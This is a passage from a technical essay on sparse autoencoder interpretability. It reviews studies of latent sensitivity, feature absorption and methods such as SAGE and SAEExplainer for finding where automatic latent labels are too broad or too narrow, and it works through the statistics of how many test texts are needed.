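For a latent that fires on "watermelon", one of the original snippets gives the retail price of a Densuke watermelon, and one of the new texts lists the ingredients of a sorbet.

Tian and colleagues first applied this test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents and an L0 of 107, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents, but only 2,061 passed their two filters. A latent had to fire often enough to supply 15 snippets, and it had to fire on at least 90% of its own snippets after they were cut to 21 tokens. The second filter matters because a latent that needs a long context will not fire on any short text. The results therefore describe only about a fifth of the sampled latents, which fire more often than the rest and are probably simpler.

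Most of these latents had high sensitivity. The interesting ones are those whose labels also scored well on the SAEBench detection test:

| Latents with a label score of at least 0.9 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,347 | 100% |
| Sensitivity of 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| Sensitivity of 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |

Across all 2,061 latents, the correlation between sensitivity and label score was only 0.24. Someone choosing latents by label score would therefore sometimes pick one that does not activate on most of the text resembling its examples.

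The latents may have failed to fire because GPT-4.1 mini wrote bad imitations. To test this, human annotators were shown several of a latent's snippets and rated how well one further text matched them, without knowing its source. They rated 62 new texts on which the latent did not fire, 24 real snippets on which it did, and 16 texts written for other latents. They called 79% of the 62 new texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real snippets. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated", whereas they rated all 16 texts written for other latents "unrelated" or "weakly related".

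These ratings are good evidence that most of the misses are real. With only 24 snippets, the 95% confidence interval for the 83% runs from about 64% to 93%, and at least one of the paper's three authors was an annotator. But bad imitations would have to be very common to explain a sensitivity of 0.2, and the ratings rule that out.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether the new texts copied the original snippets. A new text and an original snippet shared a run of five or more tokens 3.1% of the time, slightly less often than two original snippets did (3.7%). Two new texts shared such a run slightly more often (4.3%), so ten new texts are probably less varied than ten original snippets.

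A latent's coverage of its label may be well below its sensitivity, because a broad label can cover a lot of text that this test never tries. GPT-4.1 mini writes the test text and, like an explainer, is given only text on which the latent fired. Its prompt also includes an instruction not to introduce new kinds of variation. If a latent for cities in the USA has no examples that mention New York, GPT-4.1 mini might still write about New York, but nothing prompts it to.

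### Putting the label back in the prompt

Tian and colleagues mention in passing that when they added the latent's automatic label to the prompt along with the snippets, the new texts were less likely to make the latent fire. After looking at samples, they attributed this to labels sometimes being too general and imprecise, and they left the labels out.

This small remark about a preliminary experiment comes without figures, but it bears directly on whether labels are too broad. The latent and the snippets were the same with and without the label. An accurate label should have helped, or at worst made no difference, since it would only repeat what the snippets already showed. A label that is too broad lets the writer move away from the snippets, into text that doesn't activate the latent. A label that is simply wrong would also lower the rate, so we can't tell from the remark how much of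 the drop is due to breadth.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a measure called Generative Accuracy, which tests whether a language model given only a latent's label can write text that triggers the latent. Default Neuronpedia labels, written by GPT-4o mini, scored between 16 and 38 out of 100 on six SAEs for three models. Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 19 and 56. They scored higher than the default labels on all six SAEs, and GPT-5's labels did so on five.

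The choice of explainer makes a large difference to these scores for the same latents, so the latents themselves are not the only problem. We can't conclude that labels account for the whole gap between these scores and the average sensitivity of around 0.9 that Tian and colleagues found, because the models and layers differ and Tian and colleagues had removed the latents that were rare or needed long contexts.

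A latent at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B has a broad label on Neuronpedia, "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The latent didn't fire on a text written from this label, about adding a class and an accessibility label to a button in an HTML template, even though the text fits the label. The system that He and colleagues trained gave the latent a much narrower label, about the core library of the programming language Dart and a few related terms. Text written from that label made the latent fire at 136, well above its previous recorded maximum of 81.

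Their system learns from this kind of feedback. It proposes several labels for a latent, another model writes texts from each, and training favours the label whose texts produce the strongest firing. The system scored between 27 and 58 on Generative Accuracy, the best result on all six SAEs. However, a label's training score is the *highest* activation across its texts, so a label gets full credit if one text makes the latent fire strongly, even if none of the others make it fire. This discourages labels that miss the latent completely, but it doesn't directly reward coverage or stop a label from becoming too narrow. The Dart label, for example, might describe only the latent's strongest firings.

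### How many texts a test needs

Ten texts per latent is enough to find large holes and too few to find small ones. If a hole makes up a share $h$ of the text that fits the label, the chance that at least one of $n$ random test texts falls in it is

$$1 - (1-h)^n$$

For a 5% hole and ten texts, this is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. The other 60% of the time, the latent fires on all ten texts and gets a perfect score. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the test needs

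$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

or 59 texts. For small holes, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the size of the hole.

| Size of the hole | Chance that ten texts hit it | Texts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

An exception like "short" belongs in the first row if it makes up 1% of S-words, as assumed earlier. Ten firings on ten texts can't rule it out, because at 95% confidence that result is compatible with the latent failing to fire on up to 26% of the texts that fit its label.

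The formula assumes that the texts are a random sample of everything that fits the label, but generated texts are not. If a model only ever uses "sun", "sea" and "snake" as its S-words, even a thousand texts won't reveal that the latent fails to fire on "short". The figures in the table are therefore minimums. A tester can do better by listing the cases first, as Huang and colleagues did with their 20 words or phrases per label, or by choosing tests to show where the label is wrong, which the next section covers.

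A single miss doesn't show that the latent consistently misses a word or subject, because it might be due to something particular to that sentence. The natural next step is to write ten more sentences with the same word or subject and check whether the latent misses those too. This takes far fewer texts than finding the first miss did.

Low scores are much more informative than perfect ones. If all 1,347 well-labelled latents had a true rate of firing on 80% of similar text, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less by chance, because each was tested on only ten texts. If the true rate were 90%, only about two would. So at least a few of the 82 latents that scored 0.5 or less may fire more reliably than their scores suggest. Chance can't explain the 23 latents that scored 0.2 or less, since fewer than one in 10,000 latents with a true rate of 80% would score that low.

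Averages over many latents don't have this problem, because the random errors cancel out. Ten texts per latent can therefore be enough to compare SAEs, but not to make a decision about one particular latent.

### Wider SAEs are less sensitive

Tian and colleagues made that comparison with 29 Gemma Scope SAEs. Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in the SAEs with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after they adjusted for how often the latents fire.

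The same decline with width appeared in seven SAE designs from SAEBench, on two language models. It appeared even in Matryoshka SAEs, which resist absorption.

Absorption would produce both trends, since it gets worse as SAEs get wider and sparser. The filters complicate the comparison a little because they removed 51% of the latents from the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% from the widest. The direction of the result stayed the same when Tian and colleagues changed the second filter's cutoff.

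### Paraphrases and the TopK cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026; a different Huang from the 2023 study) found nearly the opposite in a different experiment. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, they tested TopK SAEs on paraphrases written by GPT-4o. They define sensitivity as the chance that a latent that fires on the original text also fires on the paraphrase.

A TopK SAE gives every latent a score and lets only the $k$ highest fire, provided that their scores are positive. The number $k$ is called the active budget. Larger SAEs often have a larger $k$ as well, so Huang, Jiang and colleagues separated the two by training SAEs for GPT-2 small at every combination of three widths and three budgets. These are the average sensitivities for latents they class as rare:

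| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget (32, 64, 128) | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

Raising the budget from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 points, while width had little effect. Reconstruction improved as the budget grew, so choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have given less reliable latents.

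They attribute this to scores crowding around the cutoff between the last latent that fires and the first that doesn't. The gap between those two latents' scores was under 0.01 in about 10% of cases with $k = 32$ and in 54% with $k = 128$. When scores are that close, a slight change in wording can reorder them, so a latent can stop firing even though its own score has barely changed. In line with this explanation, 94% of the firings closest to the cutoff disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

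Huang, Jiang and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss. When a latent fires on the original text, the new term penalises the SAE unless the latent's score on the paraphrase is safely above those of the latents just below the cutoff. On 856 texts not used to design the method, sensitivity for rare latents rose by 8.83 points, from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. A cruder approach that tried to widen the gap at the cutoff everywhere lowered sensitivity by 15.6 points and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

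The repair helped only partly, since nearly half of the rare latents' firings still disappeared. It also worked much better on GPT-2 than on other models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5 1.5B, where it was already 93%, and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

Paraphrasing is also the wrong test for some latents. If a paraphrase replaces "short" with "brief", a perfect "starts with S" latent should not activate on the new word. Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may detect details of wording that a paraphrase changes. Such latents would be scored as having low sensitivity, so the reported figures probably exaggerate how unreliable latents are.

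### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ on both width and the number of latents that fire:

| | Tian and colleagues | Huang, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Widths | About 4,000 to 1 million | 3,072 to 12,288 |
| Test texts | New texts modelled mostly on the strongest firings | Paraphrases of text on which the latent fires at all |
| What the SAE reads | Activations of single tokens | The average activation of up to 64 tokens |
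| Effect of a wider SAE | Lower sensitivity | Almost none |
| Effect of more latents firing | Higher sensitivity | Lower sensitivity for rare latents |

The findings on width may disagree because they cover different ranges. A fourfold increase that ends at 12,288 latents provides little evidence about what happens between 65,000 and a million.

SAE design can't fully explain the disagreement about how many latents fire, because the SAEBench collection includes TopK SAEs, which showed broadly the same trend as the others. A more likely reason is that the studies count different firings. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 adds the latents ranked 33rd to 128th, which are the weakest and the most easily displaced. Huang, Jiang and colleagues include all of these firings, so the average falls. Tian and colleagues mostly start from strong firings. For those, a lower cutoff makes it easier for the latent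 to fire again on similar text, so sensitivity rises. If this is right, both results can be true of the same SAE. Measuring sensitivity separately for strong and weak firings in one set of SAEs would test this explanation.

What counts as a rare latent also depends on the study. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call a latent rare if it fires on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, and they leave out anything rarer. They would leave out latent 14713, which has "words starting with S" as one of its labels and fires on 0.183% of tokens. In the million-latent SAE that Tian and colleagues tested, the average latent fires on about one token in 10,000.

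### Why low sensitivity doesn't prove absorption

Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity with a known cause. The cutoff study shows another cause, in which a latent narrowly misses the top $k$. The latents that displace it may be unrelated to its concept.

Changes in context can also stop a latent from firing. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compares prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", and records which latents fire on the noun. Some of the original latents stop firing when a compatible adjective comes before the noun. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one would expect them to keep firing and a few new ones to join them. Bolik and colleagues point out that a TopK SAE can't avoid this, because any new latent has to replace an old one. A latent that absorbs yellow shovels specifically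 is possible, but it is not the first explanation to consider.

The test itself causes some misses. In about 30% of the texts that GPT-4.1 mini wrote, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should have triggered the latent, and latents failed more often in these texts. Eight of the well-labelled latents had a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues suspect that three of them failed because the texts started too abruptly.

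As Matryoshka SAEs got wider, their sensitivity fell, even though their absorption in SAEBench got only slightly worse. Something other than absorption probably caused at least part of that decline.

High sensitivity doesn't rule out absorption, either. A latent that fires on every S-word except "short" would have a sensitivity of about 99% if "short" makes up 1% of S-words, and it would usually get a perfect score on ten texts.

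To establish absorption, a researcher has to look at what fires in the latent's place, and the texts on which the latent unexpectedly fails to fire are a good place to start. If those texts share a word or a subject, and the same other latent fires on all of them, that other latent may have absorbed the general concept. If so, its decoder direction should contain some of the concept's direction, and removing that part should change the model's answer, as Chanin and colleagues showed for latent 1085 and "short". Tian and colleagues suggest also using such texts to look for groups of latents that cover a concept reliably when no single latent does.

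## Searching for counterexamples to a label

When a language model writes test text from a label, it tends to write typical cases, and a latent can fire on all of them but miss other cases that fit the label. Researchers can instead choose cases that seem likely to prove the label wrong. For a latent labelled "starts with S", a counterexample might be an S-word on which the latent doesn't fire, as latent 6510 doesn't on "short". It might also be a word such as "table" on which the latent fires anyway. Failures to fire on S-words lower coverage, and firings on other words lower precision. The failures to fire matter most here because overly broad labels produce them, but several of the methods below test for both.

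Searching for counterexamples is nearly as old as automatic labelling. In 2023, Bills and colleagues included a revision step in which they showed the explainer counterexamples to its label and asked it to revise the label. A single sentence in which a latent doesn't fire on "short" gives the explainer evidence that it can't get from the usual snippets, even forty of them, because the latent fires in all of those.

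### Negatives that resemble the examples

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels are too broad and don't account for latents that respond to several different things. They choose test sentences by their similarity to sentences that activate the latent. A close negative is a similar sentence that doesn't activate it. If the label also fits the close negative, the label is too broad.

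They report that testing labels this way exposed biases in existing methods. Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Take the earlier latent that fires on 80% of the snippets containing its concept, and suppose that a similarity search returns 1,000 snippets, half of which contain the concept. The latent fires on 400 of those 500. It is silent on the other 100 and on the 500 snippets without the concept, so one in six silent snippets falls in the hole:

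| | Random negatives | Close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Share of negatives in the hole | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 6 |
| Chance that ten negatives include one | 0.2% | 84% |
| Average loss on a 14-snippet test with a perfect scorer | 0.0001 | 0.12 |

Both columns use the same label and latent, so a label's score depends heavily on where its negatives come from. But a score on close negatives doesn't measure coverage. If the search had returned fewer snippets with the concept, the score would have dropped less, even with the same coverage.

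Which close negatives a search finds also depends on how it measures similarity. If it measures similarity by topic, a search starting from sentences about Chicago and Boston will probably find sentences about Detroit. If the latent doesn't activate on those, the label "cities in the USA" is too broad. The search is much less likely to find counterexamples to a label such as "words starting with 's'", because a sentence containing "short" isn't particularly similar in meaning to sentences containing "sister" or "stone".

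In 2024, EleutherAI suggested also drawing hard negatives from text that activates similar latents. In absorption, the ideal source would be the absorbing latent, because it activates on exactly the text where the general latent fails to. But latent 1085's decoder direction contains so little of the "starts with S" direction that a search for latents similar to 6510 would probably miss it.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also change how the explainer writes labels. Their format divides a label into components, so the explainer can describe a latent that responds to two unrelated things without using one vague phrase for both. A label with components can also include an exception, unlike the one-word labels that Neuronpedia adopted in 2025. Their explainer refines labels step by step in a tree, so several revisions can branch from the same label. They report that the format and the tree both improved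 label quality.

### SAGE

Close negatives come from existing text. An agent can write its own test cases, look at the result and write better ones. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built such a system out of several copies of GPT-5 with different instructions. It works in a loop:

1. An explainer reads the ten top-activating snippets and proposes four labels. The instructions ask it to consider what might *not* activate the latent.
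2. For each label, the system writes a sentence that should make the latent fire if the label is right, and runs it through the model and the SAE.
3. Depending on the result, it accepts the label, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different sentence.
4. A reviewer checks whether each label has had enough tests, can ask for two or three more, and combines the accepted labels into a final description.

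One example is a latent in Qwen3 4B with the published label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It comes from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its own input. SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the latent fired on neither. SAGE's final label covers only the ending of "can't". The published label fitted its evidence, since "can't" is a negative contraction, but its coverage must be low.

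Another example shows why the two kinds of counterexample need separating. A latent in Gemma 2 2B had a label about thread synchronisation in code, especially locks. SAGE tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", and the latent did not activate. Han and colleagues present the resulting label as more precise, and it does state that ordinary locks don't count. But the old label didn't cover door locks either, so this result is not evidence against it.

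Other SAGE labels list similar inputs that don't activate the latent. For example, the label for a latent that fires on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten latents in each of four layers of three models, using GPT-5 for both. Their main measure is Generative Accuracy, the test from the previous section in which a model writes text from the label alone. A sentence succeeds if it activates the latent more than half as strongly as the strongest of the latent's top ten snippets. They also measured Predictive Accuracy, a form of simulation, on held-out snippets with high, medium and low activation.

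| Average over 12 layers | Neuronpedia's method | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Predictive Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |

We would expect this difference between the rows if the old labels were too broad. Simulation on snippets where the latent fires can't penalise a label for also covering text where the latent doesn't fire, whereas writing new text from the label can. The comparison favours SAGE, because its loop repeatedly writes a sentence from a label and checks whether the latent fires, which is also what the main measure tests. The second row, where the gain is smaller, is a more independent check.

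Even with the refined labels, 41% of the new sentences didn't reach the cutoff. Some of these failures are due to the cutoff, since a latent can fire normally at a third of its maximum. Others may be due to the small number of tests behind each label. Under the reviewer's instructions, two or three tests are enough, but a latent that fires on only 80% of the cases its label describes would still fire on three random cases in a row about half the time.

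Han and colleagues found that the loop used about 26,500 tokens per turn with ten initial labels and 31,500 with fifteen, and the extra labels barely improved accuracy.

### Positive, negative, edge and adversarial cases

In May 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando published a similar loop with a more deliberate mix of test cases. By default, each label gets 24 cases in four categories. Positive cases should make the latent fire, and negative cases should not. Edge cases test the boundary of the label, and adversarial cases are designed to show that it is wrong. A critic model then reads the failures and suggests revisions.

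The system ranks the original label and its revisions on seven measures and averages the ranks. The measures include versions of detection and fuzzing, the similarity between the label and the activating text, a language model's rating of the label, and two statistics on how much the latent's activation strength differs between text that should activate it and control text.

A revised label ranked first for 83% of 60 latents with Claude 4 Sonnet as the explainer, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini. These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear, because each original label competed with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time, or slightly less if the loop stopped early for some latents. By that standard, an average revision from Claude or Gemini was about as good as the original label,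 and an average revision from GPT-4o mini was worse. Picking the best of five labels could still help if the ranking is reliable.

In the most detailed example, a latent in Gemma 2 2B was labeled as detecting expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The revision loop showed that the latent responds to informal French, and the new labels are an obvious improvement. The old label had scored 0.89 on detection, although its measured separation between activating text and controls was zero. All four revisions described informal French about technology in nearly the same words, but their separation scores were 2.53, 2.24, 1.39 and −0.72 standard deviations. Labels that close in meaning shouldn't differ so much, so most of the spread is probably noise from small tests.

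The separation score also tolerates large holes. Suppose a latent is silent on every control and fires at one fixed strength on a share $p$ of the text that fits the label. The score, known as Cohen's $d$, is the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. With equal numbers of texts and ignoring small-sample corrections, this is

$$d = \frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}$$

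By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. A latent reaches that with a coverage of only 24%, and at 80% coverage it scores 2.8.

The default settings have the same weakness. The agent can stop once a label predicts 80% of its test cases correctly and the critic's confidence reaches 85%. If 12 of the 24 cases are positive and the latent behaves correctly on the other 12, the label can pass even if the latent fails to activate on four positive cases, a coverage of 67%. The agent records accuracy for positive cases separately, but 12 cases can reveal only large gaps in coverage.

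The loop costs little in absolute terms. In tests on 26 latents with GPT-4o mini, it used 13 model calls per latent instead of one and cost $0.0061 per latent instead of $0.0002, about 34 times as much before rounding. At that rate, an SAE with 16,384 latents would cost about $100. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that a more capable model would cost up to $0.124 per latent, or roughly $2,000 for the same SAE. At nearly three minutes per latent, one copy of the agent would take 33 days to process all the latents.

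### Training an explainer on its failures

An agent has to repeat its tests for every latent. He et al. instead train an explainer, SAEExplainer, on test results so that it writes better labels in the first place. SAEExplainer labels a latent from its decoder direction, without seeing any snippets.

Training starts from ordinary Neuronpedia labels and continues with the feedback described in the previous section, which favours the label whose texts make the latent fire most strongly. The explainer learns from pairs of labels. He and colleagues normally choose as the losing label the strongest candidate that falls short of the winner by a set margin, so the explainer learns from plausible labels that work less well, and not only from clearly bad ones. They run two rounds, and the improved explainer supplies the candidates for the second.

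Their before-and-after examples show labels getting narrower:

| Latent | Before feedback | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9386, Llama 3.1 8B | Naval ships and their specifications (0.0) | Shipbuilding, ship classes and their fates (0.8) | Building and commissioning of ships, particularly Royal Navy ones, and their fates (1.0) |
| 16352, Gemma 2 9B | HTML tags and their attributes (0.0) | Opening tag for a table footnote (0.0) | Tags for superscript text (1.0) |

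The numbers are Generative Accuracy scores. None of the texts written from the label "HTML tags and their attributes" activated the latent strongly, although superscript tags are HTML tags. The published label for latent 1943, the Dart latent from the previous section, also failed this way, with an activation of zero.

The feedback works less well for small exceptions to a label, because one text that makes the latent fire strongly is enough for full credit. If a latent fires equally strongly on 80% of the text that fits a label, and the writer produces five texts (an illustrative number), the chance that at least one makes it fire is over 99.9%. If the latent fires on only 20% of that text, the chance is still 67%. An exception like "short" would therefore almost never affect training.

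The training score also doesn't test whether a label is too narrow. GPT-5's label for latent 31936 in Llama 3.1 8B was about verbs ending in "-s", but the latent didn't fire on a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends". SAEExplainer's label was about film titles containing the word "Hates", and its text made the latent fire at 12.44, far above the recorded maximum of 2.97. But that text contained both film titles and "Hates", so the latent might fire on "Hates" anywhere, which would make the new label too narrow. Comparing "She hates Mondays" with "She Hates Mondays" would be an easy test.

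He and colleagues also looked for broad labels without running any test text. If two latents have very different decoder directions but nearly the same label, at least one label is probably vague. In 2,000 latents from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of such collisions fell from 15.9% with Neuronpedia's default labels to 3.7% with SAEExplainer's. They acknowledge that the training takes extra time and computation, and have tested it only with an explainer built on the same architecture as the model under study.

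### Latents that seemed to detect reasoning

The methods so far start with an automatic label, but researchers also name latents themselves, often after comparing two collections of text. They may name a latent "reasoning" if it fires much more on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such latents with both kinds of counterexample.

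They give a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a cue, such as the word "wait", plus a great deal of variation in phrasing and structure. They write the activation as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $g$ is random variation spread over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. Now give the SAE a decoder direction for every one of these directions, so that it could rebuild $h$ perfectly, and choose the strengths that minimise the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the total strength. The penalty lowers every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. A single strong cue survives this, but variation spread thinly over many directions doesn't. Ma, Liang and colleagues prove that the squared length of what remains of the variation is on average at most

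$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.9, or 81% of its squared length, however many other directions there are. For the variation:

| Directions that share the variation | Typical size in each | Most that can remain on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 5.4% |
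| 900 | 0.03 | 0.3% |

This differs from absorption, because no specific latent takes over from a general one. The sparsity penalty for representing the part of reasoning that varies is too high. Ma, Liang and colleagues describe the model as a simplification that motivates their experiments, and it leaves out how an SAE learns its directions.

The researchers tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they selected the 100 latents whose peak activation in 64-token passages differed most between reasoning text and general web text. They then found the words on which each latent fired most strongly and inserted a few into web text. In some trials they inserted three words, and in others short phrases or words with their usual context.

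Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded, depending on the combination. These latents fire on text that doesn't fit the name "reasoning". But the range includes weak responses, with a $d$ as low as 0.2. By the formula above, a latent that never fired on the original text could reach 0.2 by firing on 2% of the altered passages, given enough passages for statistical significance. Ma, Liang and colleagues also counted the strongest result for each latent from all the ways of inserting words. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of latents had a $d$ of at least 0.8. Cue words therefore account for many of these latents, but not always for most.

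They examined 248 of the latents that hadn't responded. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the latent detected and wrote two kinds of text:

- Text without reasoning that matched the guess. It counted as a counterexample if the latent fired above half of its highest strength on the original reasoning samples.
- Paraphrases of reasoning text that kept the logic and changed the wording. These counted if the latent stayed below 5% of that highest strength.

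The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three of each kind of counterexample. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the 248 latents. It classified none as genuine reasoning latents, with high confidence for 236. Many fired on openers such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given", and stopped firing when a paraphrase avoided them.

The paraphrases show directly that latents labeled "reasoning" miss some reasoning text, but they don't show how much. If a search tries 30 random paraphrases, a latent that activates on 90% of reasoning text will still fail to activate on three or more of them about 59% of the time. Deliberately difficult paraphrases would raise that figure. A failure rate of 100% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often an uncontroversial latent, such as one for a programming language, fails the same search. The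 result is still convincing for latents that stop activating whenever a stock phrase is removed.

Ma, Liang and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual latents chosen by this kind of comparison. Several latents together might still represent reasoning.

### Whether any of these methods measures coverage

A successful search finds at least one input that fits the label but doesn't make the latent fire. Measuring the share of fitting inputs that the latent detects also requires counting those that do make it fire, in a sample not chosen for difficulty.

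| Method | Silent on text that fits | Fires on text that doesn't fit | Closest result to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close negatives (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi) | Yes | No | None, because all negatives are silent by design |
| SAGE (Han and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, with negative controls | Generative Accuracy |
| Four kinds of test case (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | Yes | Yes | Accuracy on the positive cases |
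| SAEExplainer (He and colleagues) | Yes, but one success is enough in training | Not in training | Generative Accuracy |
| Cue words and paraphrases (Ma, Liang and colleagues) | Yes, for latents that don't respond to cue words | Yes | None, because the search stops at three |

Generative Accuracy comes closest. It would be the right quantity to report for a detector whose cutoff is half of the latent's recorded maximum, and it would count the weak firings of partial absorption as misses. It is too low as a measure of whether the latent fires at all. In both cases, it covers only the sort of text that a language model writes when given the label.

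Published error counts need careful reading because papers also define false positives and false negatives differently. Ma, Liang and colleagues count it as a false negative when a latent doesn't fire on reasoning text. In the detection measure that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use, a text that fits the label but doesn't activate the latent is a false positive, because the label predicted that the latent would fire.

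### Sweeping the vocabulary for "starts with S"

For a concept with a complete list of members, nobody has to guess where the holes are. One can simply test every member. Chanin and colleagues did much of this when they collected the tokens that their probe classified correctly and their main latents missed. The same approach can turn a broad label into an accurate one:

1. List every token in the vocabulary that contains only English letters and starts with S, ignoring a leading space. Keep "short", "Short" and "SHORT" as separate entries, because the model reads them as different tokens.
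2. Put each token into several contexts, such as a plain sentence, a list, a heading and a spelling question. Some words should come before it, since latents can fail on text that starts abruptly.
3. Record the latent's strength on the token itself. A firing elsewhere in the sentence doesn't count.
4. List the tokens on which the latent is silent in every context. Keep a second list of tokens on which it is weak or only sometimes fires, which may be cases of partial absorption.
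5. Group the silent tokens by spelling, capitalisation, meaning and frequency, and compare each group's rate of silence with the overall rate.
6. Rewrite the label to exclude the groups that are mostly silent, attach a list of the remaining exceptions, and test the new label in fresh contexts.

Testing each token in several contexts keeps random failures from being counted as exceptions. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 8,000 S-tokens and the latent randomly fails to fire 10% of the time. With one context per token, about 800 tokens would look like exceptions. With two contexts, about 80 would, and with five there would probably be none.

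Suppose the sweep finds 600 tokens on which the latent is always silent, and that it fires reliably on the other 7,400. The coverage of "starts with S" is then 92.5%. The silent tokens might fall into these groups (also invented):

| Group | S-tokens | Silent | Share silent | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals, such as "SALE" | 500 | 450 | 90% | Exclude in the label |
| Other forms of "short" | 12 | 12 | 100% | Exclude in the label |
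| Everything else | 7,488 | 138 | 1.8% | Attach as a list |

The new label is "starts with S, except in all capitals and except forms of 'short'". It fits 7,488 tokens and the latent fires on 7,350 of them, so coverage rises to 98.2%. Excluding tokens in capitals lowers precision slightly, because the latent fires on 50 of them. The other 138 tokens that fit the label are scattered exceptions with no common description. A label could account for them only by naming each one, so it is better to publish them in a list alongside the label.

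These figures count every token once. An estimate of coverage in running text should weight each token by its frequency, and a single common word can then outweigh all 450 tokens in capitals.

This search takes little computation. Testing 8,000 S-tokens in ten contexts of 15 tokens each requires 1.2 million tokens of text, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues processed to collect their examples. A program can check the first letter, so no language model is needed as a judge. Testing the rest of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens in one context each would take about 3.7 million more tokens of text and would find the non-S words on which the latent fires.

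### Exceptions that nobody would think to test

Asking a capable model for S-words that are likely to cause trouble probably wouldn't turn up "short". The model would probably suggest "sugar", which starts with a different sound, "Sean", a name with an unusual spelling, or "psychology", which sounds as if it starts with S. These are hard cases for the concept, and they are good tests of whether a latent follows spelling or sound. But "short" is an ordinary S-word, and nothing about its spelling or meaning suggests that the latent would miss it. The latent misses it because this particular SAE has a separate latent for "short" that took over the direction. Another SAE for the same model might have absorbed "small" instead.

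If a model picked tokens for 12 positive cases at random from the 8,000, it would include one of the 12 forms of "short" about 2% of the time. Real models pick common words more often, so they are more likely to include "short" but less likely to include rarer exceptions. An SAE with a limited number of latents probably gives separate latents to common words first, so if a full sweep isn't feasible, it makes sense to start with the most frequent tokens.

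SAGE succeeded with "can't" because negative contractions are a small category. English has only a couple of dozen in common use, so an agent's guesses cover nearly all of them, and "don't" and "won't" are among the first that anyone would try. Guessing works much less well for a category with thousands of members and no obvious order in which to try them.

The agents could use a sweep as one of their tools. If a program can check the label, an agent could write that program, run it over the vocabulary, and revise the label using the list of tokens that match it but don't activate the latent. The agent would then need to be creative only in grouping the exceptions, which language models should be good at.

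### When there is no complete list

No one can test the label "harmful requests" on every possible case, because there is no list of harmful requests, there are unlimited ways to phrase one, and people disagree about which ones count. Each test case is also a whole request, so a harmless-looking word can change whether it fits the label.

The closest substitute is a list of categories. A tester might write down 50 kinds of harmful request and 20 phrasings of each, in several styles and languages, and run all 1,000. If the latent misses an entire kind, such as requests about forged documents, the 20 misses will appear together and make the gap obvious. A narrower gap is much harder to find. For example, the category "weapons" might include 50 weapons, one of which another latent has absorbed, so the latent being tested doesn't fire on it. If each of the 20 phrasings names a weapon at random,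 there is a 33% chance that the missing one comes up. If it does, it will usually come up only once, and a single miss is easy to mistake for an accident.

Finer categories help only where the tester already suspects a difference. Searching real conversations, as Turner and colleagues searched existing text, would find some requests that nobody thought to list, but would still miss rare ones.

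## Deciding whether the label or the latent is at fault

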